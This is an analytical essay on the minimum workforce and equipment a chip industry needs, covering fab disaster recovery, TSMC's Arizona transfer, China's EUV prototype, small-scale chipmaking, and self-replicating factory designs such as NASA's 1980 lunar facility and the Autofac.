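Some plants have accidents often enough that a long-term minimum crew has to allow for them. Naka stopped at least five times between March 2011 and March 2022. Besides the two major cases, it took three days to recover from an earthquake in November 2016, according to Renesas, and eight days to recover from another in February 2021, according to Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*. After an earthquake in March 2022, the company missed its target of recovering within a week because some machines had failed (Renesas, 2022). Japan has far more earthquakes than most places, so a fab on stable ground could expect fewer stoppages.

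Averaged over many years, repair work takes little labour. If 2,500 outside workers had come to Naka every day from the 2011 earthquake until the first line restarted, they would have worked 205,000 days in total. That is a high estimate of the outside labour on site, because 2,500 was the peak, but it leaves out Renesas's own staff and the work done in suppliers' factories. If a disaster on that scale happened once every 20 years, repairs would average about 10,000 working days a year, the work of fewer than 50 full-time employees.

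A fab can't spread the work out like that and still recover quickly. Today, hundreds of fabs share the same equipment makers and builders, who can send thousands of people to whichever plant needs them. An industry with only one or two fabs would have to keep a large reserve of repairers, borrow people from other trades or accept a very long shutdown. With 200 repairers instead of 2,500, the same 205,000 person-days of work would take nearly three years, even with no days off. A second fab elsewhere could keep making some chips during that time and lend spare parts, so it might be better insurance than a large repair crew.

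All these recoveries also relied on working utilities and companies outside the fab. TSMC never lost its power or water, and NXP couldn't begin its restart until the utilities came back. The 2011 earthquake came closest to disabling a fab and its suppliers together. It severely damaged petrochemical plants on the coast, and hydrogen peroxide, which fabs use to clean wafers, ran short. Trains stopped and petrol was unavailable near Naka, so even delivering a machine was difficult. But pump makers could still rebuild pumps, toolmakers could send technicians from abroad, and foundries in Singapore and Taiwan could make chips. No fab in these cases had to recover after its equipment makers had also failed, so the 82 days at Naka can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

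## Building new fabs, copying existing ones and making chips on a small scale

The staff who repaired the Naka plant already knew it well. A company that opens a fab in a new country has to teach people to run it, and engineers who copy a machine without its maker's help have to work out how it was made. Both kinds of project help show how much chipmaking depends on experienced people. Hobbyists and small laboratories, however, have made working chips with very little equipment.

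### TSMC moves a process to Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab reproduced technology that already worked. The company had made 5 nm chips at Fab 18 in Taiwan since 2020, and its 4 nm processes derive from the 5 nm process. It could give the new site its existing recipes and software, but it still had to move many people there.

From April 2021, TSMC's American recruits went to Tainan for 12 to 18 months of training. AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) put their number at 600, many with little or no work experience, and projected that about 300 Taiwanese employees would go to Arizona to get the plant running. The plant needed far more than that, and by early 2024 about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees were from Taiwan, according to the technology magazine Rest of World. In May 2026, more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end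 of three-year postings, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

If 600 recruits trained for 12 to 18 months and 1,000 engineers stayed for three years, the transfer took 3,600 to 3,900 person-years for a fab that makes 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Teaching took much less time than that, because many engineers also did ordinary jobs and some probably worked on the second fab. But the total leaves out suppliers' staff. Nikkei's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* reports that some of them spent years in a "trailer city" of mobile offices beside the construction site.

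In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of people who knew how to build a chip factory, although 12,000 people were working on the site each day. The company was reportedly seeking visas for about 500 Taiwanese specialists (Gordon (2023), in *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). Weak demand for chips may also have contributed to the delay, and construction unions suspected that TSMC wanted cheap labour. The shortage Liu described was of people to build the fab and install its machines, so the delay is little evidence of how hard the fab was to run.

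Production itself went well. In April 2024, the fab began making engineering wafers, which test the process before commercial production (Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*). That October, the head of TSMC's American business said its yield was 4 percent better than at comparable sites in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). TSMC didn't publish the underlying yields, and the fab had not yet reached volume production. But after losing about $1.25 billion over four years, the Arizona business later turned a profit, which would have been difficult with poor yields.

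TSMC has to repeat part of this transfer for each new node. It sent Arizona engineers back to Taiwan to learn the 3 nm and 2 nm processes, according to a Taiwanese report relayed by Wccftech. After the tools are in place, qualifying the production lines and raising output can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. An industry that stayed on one node would avoid these repeated transfers but would still have to train replacements for people who left.

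Taiwan's own chip industry began with a much smaller transfer. In the 1970s a government research organisation sent about 40 engineers to the American company RCA for training. When they returned, they set up Taiwan's first chip factory, which opened in 1977 (Templeman and Mastro). RCA's process had features about 7,000 nm wide and far fewer steps than TSMC's 4 nm process. The factory had other staff too, but the difference from Arizona suggests older technology needs far fewer experienced teachers.

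### China copies an EUV machine

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. Export controls have kept the company from selling any EUV machine to China. Engineers in Shenzhen completed their own prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two people who knew about the secret project. The prototype fills most of a factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus.

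Former ASML engineers, some of them recently retired, built the prototype. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines. The wider effort, which the Chinese electronics company Huawei helps coordinate, involves thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. Reuters doesn't say how many people built the prototype, so the 100 graduates can't be taken as the size of that team.

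The engineers also had ready-made parts, including some salvaged from older ASML machines, others bought second-hand, and components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. And they knew from the start that EUV lithography could work. TechInsights' *Huawei announces 5nm* argues that copying a known solution is far cheaper and much faster than inventing one, and considers a Chinese EUV technology "just a matter of time". But the people who spoke to Reuters thought copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

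By December 2025 the prototype was producing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had made no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype had still made no chips in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Huawei's Richard Yu said in late September that China was still developing EUV machines and for now relied on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses longer wavelengths (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026).

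In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15 W EUV light source. It claimed that 90 percent of the parts were Chinese, but mass production was three to five years away (Li (2026), *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines have used sources of about 250 W or more, so with the same optics and resist, each exposure at 15 W would take at least 17 times as long. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo (2026)) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. That doesn't necessarily contradict the 2030 target, because a prototype could make a few working chips years before any chipmaker would want to buy one.

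Even the older technology is proving hard to copy. China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the maker planned about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

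### Knowledge that isn't in the manual

An American engineer who trained at Fab 18 told Rest of World that trainees mostly watched others solve problems. He compared it to watching a teacher solve 500 maths problems without trying any yourself. A recipe gives the temperature and gas flow for a step, but it may not include the slightly different setting that one of ten supposedly identical machines needs, or which small change in a reading comes before a failure. People learn this by adjusting a machine and seeing what happens to the wafers.

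Intel tried to get around this problem with a policy called Copy Exactly. Its engineers copied a working fab as closely as they could, including details that seemed unimportant, and needed approval to change anything. The policy makes sense if nobody knows which details matter, because copying everything lets a company transfer some tacit knowledge without having to identify it.

China's project is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than TSMC's Arizona fab, because much of what the Chinese engineers lacked was recorded but secret. ASML has drawings, software and test results that would have saved them years. TSMC had all its own documents and still sent more than 1,000 people to Arizona. Some of the difficulty there came from language, as trainees struggled with meetings in Mandarin and badly translated documents. These would be no obstacle to an AI system that understands Chinese.

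Workers can also practice away from the production line. TSMC used virtual reality to rehearse responses to fires and chemical leaks, and AmCham Taiwan's *Why is TSMC Building a Fab in the American Desert?* (2022) reports that the technology can shorten new engineers' orientation from six months to four. But orientation is only the start of learning the job, and those engineers still had experienced colleagues to ask.

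### If every chip worker disappeared

Cotra and Lee discuss how much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

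Nobody has run such an experiment, and there are important differences between it and the projects above. TSMC took about three and a half years from the start of construction in Arizona to volume production. Lee's survivors wouldn't have to put up a building, but they would have to learn without the teachers TSMC had. If they could get into the fabs' computers, they would also have the recipes stored there, which are much more useful than textbooks.

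Lee's scenario leaves out retired employees and people who have moved to other industries. China's EUV project relied on such people. If they survived, they could restart simpler fabs much sooner than Lee suggests. Restarting the newest fabs would be harder, since few people have retired from jobs on a 2 nm process. The survivors would also have to act quickly, because idle machines deteriorate and the fabs' suppliers would have lost their staff too. An estimate of decades therefore seems plausible for leading-edge chips but too long for chips like those Taiwan made in 1977.

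Cotra has two replies to the idea that AI systems would face the same problem. One is that companies will already have trained AI on the work, because automating it is profitable. An employer might record manual work for such training with cameras like those on the desks in Shenzhen, although the people there were filming for other engineers. Video doesn't capture how tightly a technician turns a bolt, for example, but force sensors could record some of what it misses. This reply only covers jobs that someone has automated before the people go, and automating a rare repair at a small supplier may never be worth the cost.

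Her other reply is that AI may become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, try the work, do it badly at first and improve. But its experiments would still have to wait for wafers. If solving a problem took ten full passes through a leading-edge fab, each lasting three months and depending on the result of the last, processing the wafers alone would take two and a half years. Engineers shorten this by testing a few steps at a time and by using different settings for each wafer in a batch, and an AI could do the same. A mistake during trial and error could also destroy a machine that nobody can replace.

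### Chips from a garage, a university and a cabinet

A very simple chip requires much less knowledge. Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018. By 2021 he had made the Z2, which has 100 transistors. Its features are about 10 µm, roughly the same size as those of Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971. His main equipment was a hot plate, a tube furnace, a vacuum chamber, a microscope and a lithography system built around a projector.

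Zeloof bought wafers that already had a thin insulating layer and a layer of polysilicon on top, because depositing polysilicon normally takes silane, a gas that catches fire in air. A commercial fab had therefore done two of the most delicate steps.

He reported that at least one of his 15 chips worked completely. If exactly one did, and faults occurred at random among the 100 transistors on each chip, each transistor had about a 97.3 percent chance of working, because 0.973¹⁰⁰ is about 1/15. A chip like the 4004, with 2,300 transistors, would then work about once in 10²⁷ attempts. To have an even chance of making a working 4004, he would have to make transistor faults about 90 times rarer. Much of the equipment in a commercial fab exists to prevent faults.

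Universities can make larger circuits because they have professional tools and staff to maintain them. In 2019 a team led by Max Shulaker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 transistors. The transistors were made from carbon nanotubes instead of silicon, but much of the manufacturing equipment was similar to that in a silicon fab. The paper had 14 authors, who also relied on the people who ran the cleanroom.

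Japan's Minimal Fab is an attempt to shrink the whole factory. The national research institute AIST developed it with a group of companies, and it uses wafers 12.5 mm across. Each step has its own machine, a cabinet about 30 cm wide, and an operator carries wafers between cabinets in sealed containers. Only the air inside the machines has to be clean, so the factory needs no cleanroom. It needs no masks either, because the lithography machine projects patterns directly using tiny moving mirrors.

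| | Zeloof's Z2 | MIT's processor | Minimal Fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 14 authors, plus cleanroom staff | Designed for a few operators |
| Equipment | Home-made and second-hand tools | Shared university cleanroom | A row of small machines, one for each kind of step |
| Smallest features | About 10 µm | About 1.5 µm | About 0.5 µm |
| Transistors per chip | 100 | Over 14,000 | Room for about a million, but demonstrations are far simpler |
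| Bought in | Coated wafers, resist, acids, dopants | Wafers, purified nanotubes, gases, design software | Small wafers, resist, gases, the machines |

The figure of a million transistors is calculated from Intel's first Pentium processor, which fitted 3.1 million into 294 mm² with 0.8 µm features. At that density, a 12.5 mm wafer has room for about 1.3 million. A Minimal Fab makes very little, however. Even if a line finished a wafer every minute, day and night, a month's wafers would have the same total area as about 75 ordinary 300 mm wafers.

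These cases show that the crew inside a fab can be very small when other people make the wafers, chemicals and tools. They don't show that one person, or 14, could make a chip without them. The Minimal Fab needs no building full of filtered air, but its cabinets still contain pumps, motors and electronics, including chips.

Chips this simple would also be almost useless for AI. A 4004 carried out at most about 92,000 instructions a second, on four-bit numbers. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell processor, can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. Matching that rate would take nearly 50 billion 4004s, even if each instruction counted as one eight-bit operation. At half a watt each, they would draw about 25 GW, about the output of 25 large nuclear reactors. The real number would be higher, because the 4004 needed many instructions to multiply two eight-bit numbers.

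### How many older chips match a new one

A 28 nm chip, which needs no EUV, is a more realistic substitute. Two examples show how much the energy used per operation depends on the design. The Tesla K40 is an NVIDIA graphics processor from 2013. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in 2015, does little except the multiplication and addition that AI models need. Dividing a processor's power by its operations per second gives the energy per operation, here in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

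| | Tesla K40 | First TPU | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 28 nm | 28 nm | 4 nm |
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | Not published | 208 billion |
| Peak operations per second | 4.3 trillion (32-bit) | 92 trillion (8-bit) | 4,500 trillion (8-bit) |
| Maximum power | 235 W | 75 W | 1,000 W |
| Energy per operation | 55 pJ | 0.8 pJ | 0.2 pJ |
| Number needed to match one B200 | About 1,050 | About 49 | 1 |
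| Power for that number | About 250 kW | 3.7 kW | 1 kW |

Together, 1,050 K40s contain about 7.5 trillion transistors, 36 times as many as one B200. But most of the gap between the K40 and the B200 comes from their design. The TPU used the same node as the K40 but needed about a seventieth of the energy per operation, because it worked with shorter numbers and had 65,536 simple multipliers in a grid. The B200 needs about a quarter as much energy per operation as the TPU.

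The figure of 49 is still optimistic. The first TPU could run trained models but was not built to train them. It could also read only 34 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 8,000 for the B200, so matching the B200's memory speed would take 235 TPUs. Google's engineers calculated that a faster type of memory would have let the TPU read data more than five times as fast, which would bring the number back to about 49. The chips would also need time and energy to exchange data that a B200 moves within one package.

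Without EUV, Huawei has to make up for older manufacturing through design. It shortens the wiring in its phone processors with a method called "logic folding" and improves the rest of the system, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026). Fabs can also print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds steps and therefore work.

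### Whether a simpler fab saves labour

Older chips need more wafers for the same computation. A B200 contains two chips of roughly 800 mm² each, so a 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 chips, enough for 32 processors. The TPU is at most 331 mm², so a wafer holds about 177. Replacing the 32 B200s from one wafer takes 1,568 TPUs, or about nine wafers. Defects reduce this difference because a fault in a smaller chip wastes less silicon. If both nodes have one fatal defect in every 10 cm² and partly faulty chips can't be used, replacing one wafer of B200s takes between five and six wafers of TPUs.

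TSMC plans 50 jobs per 1,000 monthly wafers at its Dresden fab, which will make 28 nm chips among others, compared with 90 in the original plan for two Arizona fabs. A simpler fab still needs more people for the same computation, because it has to make more wafers. If nine wafers at the Dresden rate replace one at the Arizona rate, they take five times as much fab labour. Customers would also need more boards, cables and electricity.

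The saving is upstream, where an industry that gave up EUV would no longer need the teams behind its mirrors, lasers and light sources. Much of that workforce is probably fixed, so the best choice depends on output. The two options need the same number of people when

Q = F / (v₂ − v₁)

Q is monthly output, measured in thousands of leading-edge wafers or in older chips with the same total computing power. F is the extra fixed workforce that EUV requires, and v₁ and v₂ are the fab jobs per unit of Q for leading-edge and older chips respectively. From the figures above, v₁ is 90 and v₂ is 450. If F were 10,000, a guess based on the size of ASML and its main suppliers, Q would be about 28, or 28,000 leading-edge wafers a month. That is enough for almost 900,000 B200s if every chip worked.

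Older chips would need fewer people than EUV chips only below the break-even output. If each fab job also required one more job at a supplier, that output would halve to 14,000 wafers a month. In either case, an industry that only had to make a few thousand AI processors a month would probably save labour by staying at 28 nm, but one that had to match today's largest data centres might not.

Even 28 nm needs immersion DUV machines, which China has spent years trying to copy. An industry could avoid those too by going back to 130 nm, but transistor density would fall to about a twentieth. Matching one B200 would then take around 1,000 chips the size of a TPU, and more if they ran more slowly.

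## Designs for factories that copy themselves

None of the chip lines described so far, from TSMC's largest fabs to the cabinets of the Minimal Fab, can make another chip line. They all buy their machines from other companies. Since the 1940s, a few mathematicians and engineers have tried to design systems that make all their own parts. These designs are relevant to how small a complete industry could be, but most rely on imported microchips, which are the hardest part to make.

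### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machines that copy themselves, according to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA study (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins each right one to the last until it has built another machine.

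Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses its tape in two ways. It first follows the instructions on the tape to build the new machine's body, and then copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which answers sceptics who argued that such a machine would need a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on forever.

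Von Neumann also worked out a version on a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this grid could act as a universal constructor, which can build any machine that a given set of parts allows, including itself.

The proof shows that self-copying involves no logical contradiction, but it assumes an unlimited supply of parts. The more finished those parts are, the easier copying is. Copying would be trivial if a robot only had to put a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot, but in a chip industry, nearly all of the work is making the parts.

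### A hundred tonnes on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team meeting in California designed a robotic factory intended to make its own parts. It would start as a 100-tonne "seed" landed on the Moon, which would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. The factory would then use lunar soil and about 1.7 MW of solar power to make 100 tonnes of its own machinery per working year.

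Mining robots would dig up soil and carry it to chemical plants, which would separate the minerals and extract the elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates of mass:

| Subsystem | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1.0 |
| Paving robots | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
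| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2.0 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The team chose a 100-tonne seed partly because NASA could plausibly deliver that much, and partly because some equipment was already close to the size below which its weight would stop falling in proportion to its output. For an acid plant, that limit was about a tonne, and the seed had two of 1.25 tonnes each.

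The one-year copying time was also an assumption, from which the team worked out how fast each subsystem would have to run. The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF is the Lunar Manufacturing Facility) assumes that an average part weighs 0.1 kg, so the factory has about a million parts. If a casting robot made moulds for 100 parts at a time, it would need to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or about 30 seconds per part. The team thought this was feasible, but nobody had built such a robot.

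If each factory made one copy a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, the first of them spent unpacking. If all the existing factories worked together on each new one, there would be more than 12,000, because each addition would speed up the next. But the study's growth table allows two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would have to stop during the two-week lunar night.

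### The chip plant inside the seed

The lunar factory is unusual among these designs because it was meant to make its own chips. The study's appendix lists the chip plant at 7 tonnes and 20 kW, citing a personal communication, but the summary table lists it at 3 tonnes. The table's low-end total of 63.1 tonnes can't include either figure, because it allows only 137 kg for all parts fabrication.

The seven-tonne figure was for 1980 chips, which had features a few thousand nanometres wide. Today, an economically viable logic fab needs a cleanroom of about 28,000 square metres, two and a half times the area of the lunar factory. One EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, a tenth as many as the team allowed for all the equipment on the Moon.

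A factory using simpler chips would have had to make a great many of them. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. If the factory stored this in the 64-kilobit memory chips that were new in 1980, each copy would need more than four million of them. A factory would need far fewer modern chips, since one memory module could hold the whole description, but each chip is much harder to make.

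### Three ways to measure closure

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make. The NASA team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. For the parts, it asked whether the factory could make every kind, enough of each, and fast enough.

The team did its most careful work on chemical elements. For each element n, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process for every kilogram of machinery:

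Rₙ = Oₙ / (EₙIₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil's mass, and Eₙ is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant recovers. If the factory processes R kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, it gets only a fraction R/Rₙ of the element it needs when R is less than Rₙ.

Copper is a good example. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed 93 percent recovery. If copper made up 0.1 percent of the machinery, the factory would have to process about 75 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team planned for 40 kg, which would supply only 54 percent of the copper needed. If the factory had enough of everything else, its closure by mass would still be 99.95 percent.

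Freitas and Zachary (1981) compared three lists of materials. A factory that used all 84 elements in their list for American industry would need almost 3,000 kg of soil per kilogram of output. The lunar design, with 18 elements, would need 45 kg. All three lists reached 90 percent closure with 2 to 14 kg, so most of the digging would be for the last few percent. They concluded that sending 5 to 10 percent of the mass from Earth might be cheaper.

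The lunar design was meant to need nothing more from Earth after the seed landed, but its margins were thin. Processing 4,000 tonnes of soil a year would yield about 200 kg of hydrogen, and the plan used all of it, including 5 percent set aside for leaks and other losses.

To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have needed a complete parts list, which it expected would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. It argued instead that ordinary machines consist of common parts such as bolts, shafts and pipes, and that the factory could make those. The team therefore had not shown that the design would reach its goal of 100 percent closure. Its case was reasonable for the elements but much weaker for the parts.

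### What a small import can stop

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) aimed to survey every self-copying system publicly known at the time. It reports that earlier studies of space manufacturing had found 90 to 96 percent closure attainable, but those studies were of factories that made particular products, such as solar cells, and did not copy themselves. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts", because a body needs vitamins in tiny amounts but can't make them all.

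If a factory of mass M has closure c by mass, a stock S of imported parts is enough for

N = S / (M(1 − c))

copies. With 96 percent closure, a 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imports per copy, so a 40-tonne stock allows ten copies and then growth stops. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be eight after three years, and the stock would run out during the fourth with 11 in existence. Those 11 would have no imported parts left for repairs.

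| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Copies from 40 tonnes of imports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 |
| 99.99% | 10 kg | 4,000 |

Closure can be lower when measured by types of part. The lunar factory's million parts were assumed to be of about 1,000 kinds. If the imported 4 percent contained 200 of those kinds, closure by type would be 80 percent. If the only imports were 10 kg of chips, closure by mass would be 99.99 percent, but the factory couldn't make a working copy without them.

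Light parts such as chips are easy to stockpile. A self-copying factory that made solar panels could run for a long time on a few tonnes of them. Stockpiling helps much less if the industry has to make AI processors, because chips are then the main product, and an imported stock would limit how many processors the industry could ever install.

Information closure is the share of a system's instructions and control that the system supplies itself. A factory could make every part it needed, including chips, while thousands of people on Earth steered its robots. Freitas and Merkle would still call it self-replicating, because they define the term by what the factory builds, regardless of who controls it. They regard computer viruses, which spread without human control, as proof that full information closure is possible. But a virus only copies a file onto computers that people have built and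 powered, so it is poor evidence that software could supply all the tacit knowledge a fab needs.

### Importing the chips

Chips are usually the first "vitamin part", a part the factory imports instead of making, because the equipment that makes them is far heavier than the chips themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer, Friedman, who said that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. They put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to 1. For a mission that pays by the kilogram, sending the chips is the obvious choice until the factory needs very large numbers of them.

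Other designs from this period made the same choice or didn't settle the question. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a workshop's plan for a 37-tonne lunar installation that would copy its main machines in 90 days. The plan was based on the output of a six-tonne chemical plant, which would produce 8 tonnes of aluminium, 3 of iron and 12 of silicon in that time, as well as oxygen. Those solids total 23 tonnes, too little for a second 37-tonne installation. The machines to be copied were a chemical plant, a machine shop and a launcher for lunar material, and did not include a chip plant.

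*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; model first published in 2013) proposes starting with a system too simple to copy itself. People on Earth would operate the first robots remotely. The second generation of machines would be cruder than the first, because the robots would have to make them from poor lunar metals. Each later generation would be more capable.

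| Generation | Source of electronics |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines from Earth |
| 2 | Electronics boxes from Earth |
| 3 | Circuit boards made on the Moon, chips from Earth |
| 4 | Chips still imported while the industry builds lithography machines |
| 5 | Chips made on the Moon |
| 6 | Everything made on the Moon |

The whole process would take about 20 years and require as little as 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth. It would leave 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots on the Moon. If the six generations took equal time, each would last a little over three years.

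Metzger and colleagues accept that making chips requires heavy, advanced equipment. They include it because an exponentially growing industry would eventually need so many chips that launching even those from Earth would cost too much. But their schedule depends on robots being able, within a couple of decades, to build lithography machines as easily as people do on Earth, and China's EUV project shows that people find it hard. The lunar industry could start with much simpler lithography, but the model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of the people operating the robots from Earth. Its 12 tonnes are therefore little guide to how much human labour the plan would take.

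Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein, by contrast, limited their design for a partly self-replicating space probe to existing or near-term technology. They estimated that the probe could reproduce about 70 percent of its own mass. It would carry microchips and other complex electronics from Earth for its copies. That percentage is lower than in the other designs, but it doesn't depend on the probe making chips.

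### How fast robot factories could multiply

More recent estimates concern factories on Earth. An "industrial explosion" is the idea that once AI can direct robots to do all physical work, robot factories could build more robot factories at an accelerating rate. A 2025 calculation compares the value of factories and machines with the value they add each year. American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night with better management might reduce this to a year.

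In a second calculation, a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. With the factories needed to make the robots and cheaper AI labour included, the result is again about a year.

The first method assumes that all output goes into making more machinery. Economies today invest about a fifth of their output, and at that rate doubling would take five years instead of one. Money is also an imperfect measure, because a dollar's worth of furniture can't replace a dollar's worth of vacuum pumps.

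The first calculation includes chip production only as a small part of an average. Applying the same method to a fab gives a much longer doubling time. A $20 billion fab that makes 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, at TSMC's average of about $8,000 per wafer, earns $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion a year. It would take five to ten years to earn its own cost, or about half as long if its wafers sold for twice the average. Both estimates are optimistic because some of the revenue pays for materials. Prices would change in an automated economy, but a one-year average doubling time doesn't mean that fabs could double in a year.

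Energy provides another check. If making a kilogram of machinery takes e joules, and the system has p watts of power per kilogram of its own mass, the copying time is at least

T = e / p

At 100 million joules and 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, T is between four months and three years. The lunar seed had about 17 watts per kilogram, so in a working year it could spend over 500 million joules on each kilogram of its copy. Here too, the chips weigh so little that they barely affect an average over all the machinery.

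In some forecasts, later doublings take only days or weeks, based partly on the fact that fruit flies can double their numbers in days. But flies eat food that other organisms have already made, while a factory that starts from rock has to spend energy extracting and purifying its materials first.

### A machine shop in a box

The Autofac is a much smaller proposed design, a metal box one metre on each side that weighs about 50 kg and is full of miniature machine tools and robot arms. It would copy itself in an estimated five weeks. The estimate assumes that a machinist would need about a year to build the equipment of a full-sized machine shop. Making everything a fifth as large cuts the time to a fifth. Working without rest cuts it to a quarter of that, but the robots are clumsier than a machinist, which doubles the time to a tenth of a year.

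This method covers only metalworking. By mass, the inputs are 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including all the electronics. Other Autofacs could eventually build a steel mill and wind turbines, but each new box would still need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram from outside. One version of the plan has a billion boxes, which would need about a million tonnes of these packs.

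The AI that controls the boxes would also run mostly in a distant data centre. The five-week estimate is therefore for copying a machine shop that relies on an existing chip industry for its electronics and for the chips that run its AI. It is uncertain whether the boxes could work that fast, because the estimate assumes that miniature tools and robots can do nearly everything a machinist does.

### Whether simpler designs can close the loop

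The main objection to all these plans is that every machine needs other machines to make it. Freitas and Gilbreath expressed this as a condition. If making each kind of part requires, on average, r new kinds of part, a factory that starts with P kinds ends up with

P + Pr + Pr² + … = P / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Starting from 1,000 kinds, the total is 2,000 when r is 0.5 but 10,000 when r is 0.9. Industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, so a finite list must exist. That list could still be almost as long as the world economy's, and in 1980 the team regarded the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy as unknown.

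Designers can reply that today's industry uses many inputs because they're cheaper or slightly better, and that a factory built to copy itself could use fewer. The NASA team counted perhaps 300 manufacturing techniques and proposed four for the basic parts: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. An Autofac might use four sizes of screw and a few alloys. Modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, but hardened steel tools also work, and a shop can soften, reshape and reharden them when they wear down.

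Such substitutions can add new requirements. The steel in those cutting tools contains uncommon metals such as tungsten or molybdenum, which somebody has to mine. Simpler parts may also be heavier or wear out sooner, so the factory must do more work to copy itself. These drawbacks seem acceptable for bolts, frames and motors, where an old design does roughly the same job as a new one.

Chips are harder to simplify because their usefulness depends on how many transistors they hold. A factory could probably control its furnaces and lathes with chips like those of 1980. It could not run today's AI models on them at any reasonable scale, so an AI that directed the factory would have to run on better chips from somewhere else. Chips made at 28 nm would be good enough to run the AI, but to make them the factory would also have to produce immersion lithography machines and most of a modern fab's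 inputs.

### What people have built

The NASA team proposed four stages of demonstration, which are still a useful scale for judging progress. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts. In the second, it would also build other useful products. In the third, it would make its parts from metal bars and sheets. In the fourth, the system would start from ore and soil.

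People have done simple versions of the first stage. In the 1950s, several researchers made small devices that could copy themselves in special surroundings. The geneticist Lionel Penrose, for example, made wooden pieces that hooked up into pairs when shaken together with an already linked pair. RepRap 3D printers, from the 2000s, can print many of their own plastic parts, but people assemble the printers and buy the motors and chips.

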